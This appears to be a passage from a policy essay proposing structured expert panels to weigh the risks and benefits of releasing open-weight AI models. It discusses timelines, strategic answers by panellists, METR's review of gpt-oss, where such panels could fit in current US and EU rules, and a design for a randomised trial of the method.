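SaferAI's procedure takes weeks or months when each expert gives 50 estimates, according to Murray and colleagues. A panel on one release needs far fewer estimates, but it has a deadline. Under an executive order of June 2026, companies can voluntarily give the US government access to new models up to 30 days before wider release, as Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026) reported. The invented panel could just finish in that time, with a week for the definitions and first round, a week for the discussion and second round, and two weeks for the trial.

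This schedule leaves no time for recruiting. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, set up a standing committee to deal with this problem during the Covid-19 pandemic. The committee first met on 11 March 2020 and had produced eleven short reports (called rapid expert consultations) about a month later, according to the National Academies' *Standing Committee on Emerging Infectious Diseases and 21st Century Health Threats*. A standing pool of people from both camps could make a release panel similarly quick.

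The National Academies used the same format for AI in June 2026. *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (Bliss, England and Vigna, 2026) drew on outside experts and a discussion at a cybersecurity forum. Five named reviewers commented on it, but the Academies didn't ask them to endorse its conclusions. The Academies had said in advance that it would contain no formal findings or recommendations. Not having to negotiate a consensus presumably saved time.

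A consultation like this gives decision-makers a quick overview, but it isn't designed to show which facts or values divide people over a particular model. Galvin (2026) reports in *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks* that Bliss and colleagues thought restricting access to the most advanced models might buy time for defenders, but that resilient systems would matter more in the long run. Hana and Jo could agree with that and still disagree about whether to release this model now.

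The panel itself needn't take much work. Six people working 40 hours each is 240 hours in total, or six weeks of one person's work. The trial would probably take more. Simulating the experts would take even less work than the panel, but simulated estimates aren't always close to real ones. In SaferAI's comparison, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower.

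The company may also change the model while the panel is working. Tse and colleagues recommend retesting the affected parts whenever a developer materially changes a model's training, tools or form of release. A panel could likewise repeat only the estimates that the change affects.

### Strategic answers and vague demands

Jo could exaggerate the risk, as reviewer B did, by reporting 3% while believing 1%. Asking for the weights last makes this harder, but a determined panellist can guess how the organisers will use the numbers.

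The forecasts for the trial offer a better check. If Jo exaggerates the risk by claiming that the testers will probably succeed, the result will count against that claim within two weeks. One result proves little, since something with a 60% chance doesn't happen 40% of the time, but members of a standing pool would build a track record over several panels.

People can also protect their position by never saying what would change it, much as the power-line experts protected theirs by refusing to debate. When OpenAI was preparing to release the gpt-oss weights in 2025, outside reviewers from METR asked for clear criteria for when a model would count as "High" risk. OpenAI replied that it relied on a holistic process, and later that it had internal thresholds for biological and chemical risk, which it didn't share. A company may have good reasons for this, because a fixed threshold can miss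 dangers that nobody foresaw, but it leaves outsiders unable to tell which result would have stopped the release.

Critics can do the same by asking for another test after every reassuring result. A panel can't force anyone to name a crux, but it can publish that a member didn't. That isn't proof of bad faith. Kemal, for example, has an honest reason for keeping his choice whatever the trial shows.

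### Secret evidence and the choice of reviewers

METR's review of gpt-oss is the closest public precedent for a panel on an open-weight release. METR (2025) examined the methods behind OpenAI's retraining tests and made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI reported adopting nine. METR judged that OpenAI had at least partly addressed all six urgent recommendations, so the review seems to have improved the tests.

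OpenAI controlled what the reviewers could consider. It accepted only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not judge whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that let OpenAI review and approve its account. It removed a reference to a confidential draft at OpenAI's request, although it says its conclusions stayed the same. A company that wants people to trust a release panel should let somebody else appoint it and agree in advance that the panel can publish everything except dangerous details.

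Some evidence will be too sensitive for most panellists to see. The June executive order set up classified tests run by the National Security Agency, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026). The panel could choose one member with the necessary clearance from each camp, such as Hana and Maya, show them the evidence, and publish their estimates from before and after. If Maya's estimate falls from 2.5% to 0.5% and Hana's doesn't change, the others learn that the evidence is reassuring without seeing it. They still have to trust Maya, but that is easier than trusting the company. If the two estimates move in opposite directions, the evidence hasn't settled their disagreement.

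### Where a panel could fit in current rules

Tse and colleagues' framework, which Concordia AI wrote with Z.ai, sorts models into three zones. Developers can release the weights of a green-zone model and should suspend the release of a red-zone model. For a yellow-zone model, they choose among staged release, access for vetted researchers and other restricted forms. Tse and colleagues accept that people will reach different conclusions about the same model, partly because they tolerate different amounts of risk. A panel could help a developer choose in the yellow zone, and could show whether a dispute is about tolerance for risk.

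OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the gpt-oss tests. OpenAI's questions before that release were factual ones about the model's capabilities. A panel could also give the group estimates for alternatives such as a delay, and a separate account of the values involved.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary guidance for complying with the AI Act. According to Özcan and colleagues, it encourages developers of open-weight models to focus on safeguards and documentation before release. A developer could include a panel's estimates and the minority's reasons in that documentation.

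The American review system offers less of an opening for such a panel. In August 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) and *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reported that it would exempt open models, or at least those made by American companies. The government had still not published the framework in mid-October, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) complained that this left it unclear which models were covered. If the exemption holds, the review will leave out open releases, which nobody can undo.

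Scientific journals could use a panel for papers that might help attackers. The options would be to publish in full, to delay publication until the people at risk have had time to protect themselves, or to share the details only with vetted readers. Referees can judge whether an attack on an encryption system works, but they may know little about how quickly banks can replace their keys. An editor could run the panel while the referees check the paper.

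No developer or regulator appears to have published the results of a panel like this for a release in 2025 or 2026. SaferAI used IDEA but wasn't advising on a particular release, and METR reviewed a release without estimating its risks and benefits. Governments may have consulted experts privately. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models and lifted the restrictions about three weeks later, according to DW. The government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Three weeks would have been enough for two rounds of estimates, but probably not for a trial as well.

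### A trial of the method

Researchers could test the combined procedure against ordinary consultation by having panels use each method to consider the same release. A developer would need to supply a file on a real model, along with the sealed result of a test it had run but not published. The researchers would then randomly assign panels of six, each with members from both camps, to one of the two methods. In an ordinary consultation, the members would read the same file and spend the same number of hours in a chaired discussion, and the chair would then write a summary.

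The main outcome would be how well each method identified what the dispute depended on. Before anyone opened the sealed result, the facilitator or chair would estimate how likely each member was to change their choice under each possible result. The researchers would then reveal the result and ask the members to choose again in private. They could use the Brier score to check the estimates against these new choices. For the invented panel, the facilitator should give a high probability of change for Hana, Ivan and Lucia if the testers succeed, and for Jo, Lucia and Maya if they fail.

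The members would also forecast questions that will be settled within six months, whatever the company decides, such as whether a competitor will publish a similar model. Scoring these forecasts would show whether the procedure makes people more accurate. The researchers could also check whether averaging the private first-round estimates would have done as well. They should report separately how much closer the two camps' choices became, since agreement isn't the aim.

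The trial would have to be large, because each panel counts as one observation. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, the researchers would need about 64 panels for each method, or 768 people in total. With 20 panels for each method, or 240 people, they could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations. The smaller trial might be enough for a first attempt, because a company is unlikely to adopt an elaborate procedure for a small improvement.

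Security professionals could fill most of the places, but people who have publicly taken a side may find it harder to change their choice. The researchers should therefore recruit some panels from real opponents and report those panels' results separately. If the chairs of ordinary consultations predict changes of mind as well as the facilitators, the private rounds, weights and swap tests aren't worth using for this purpose.
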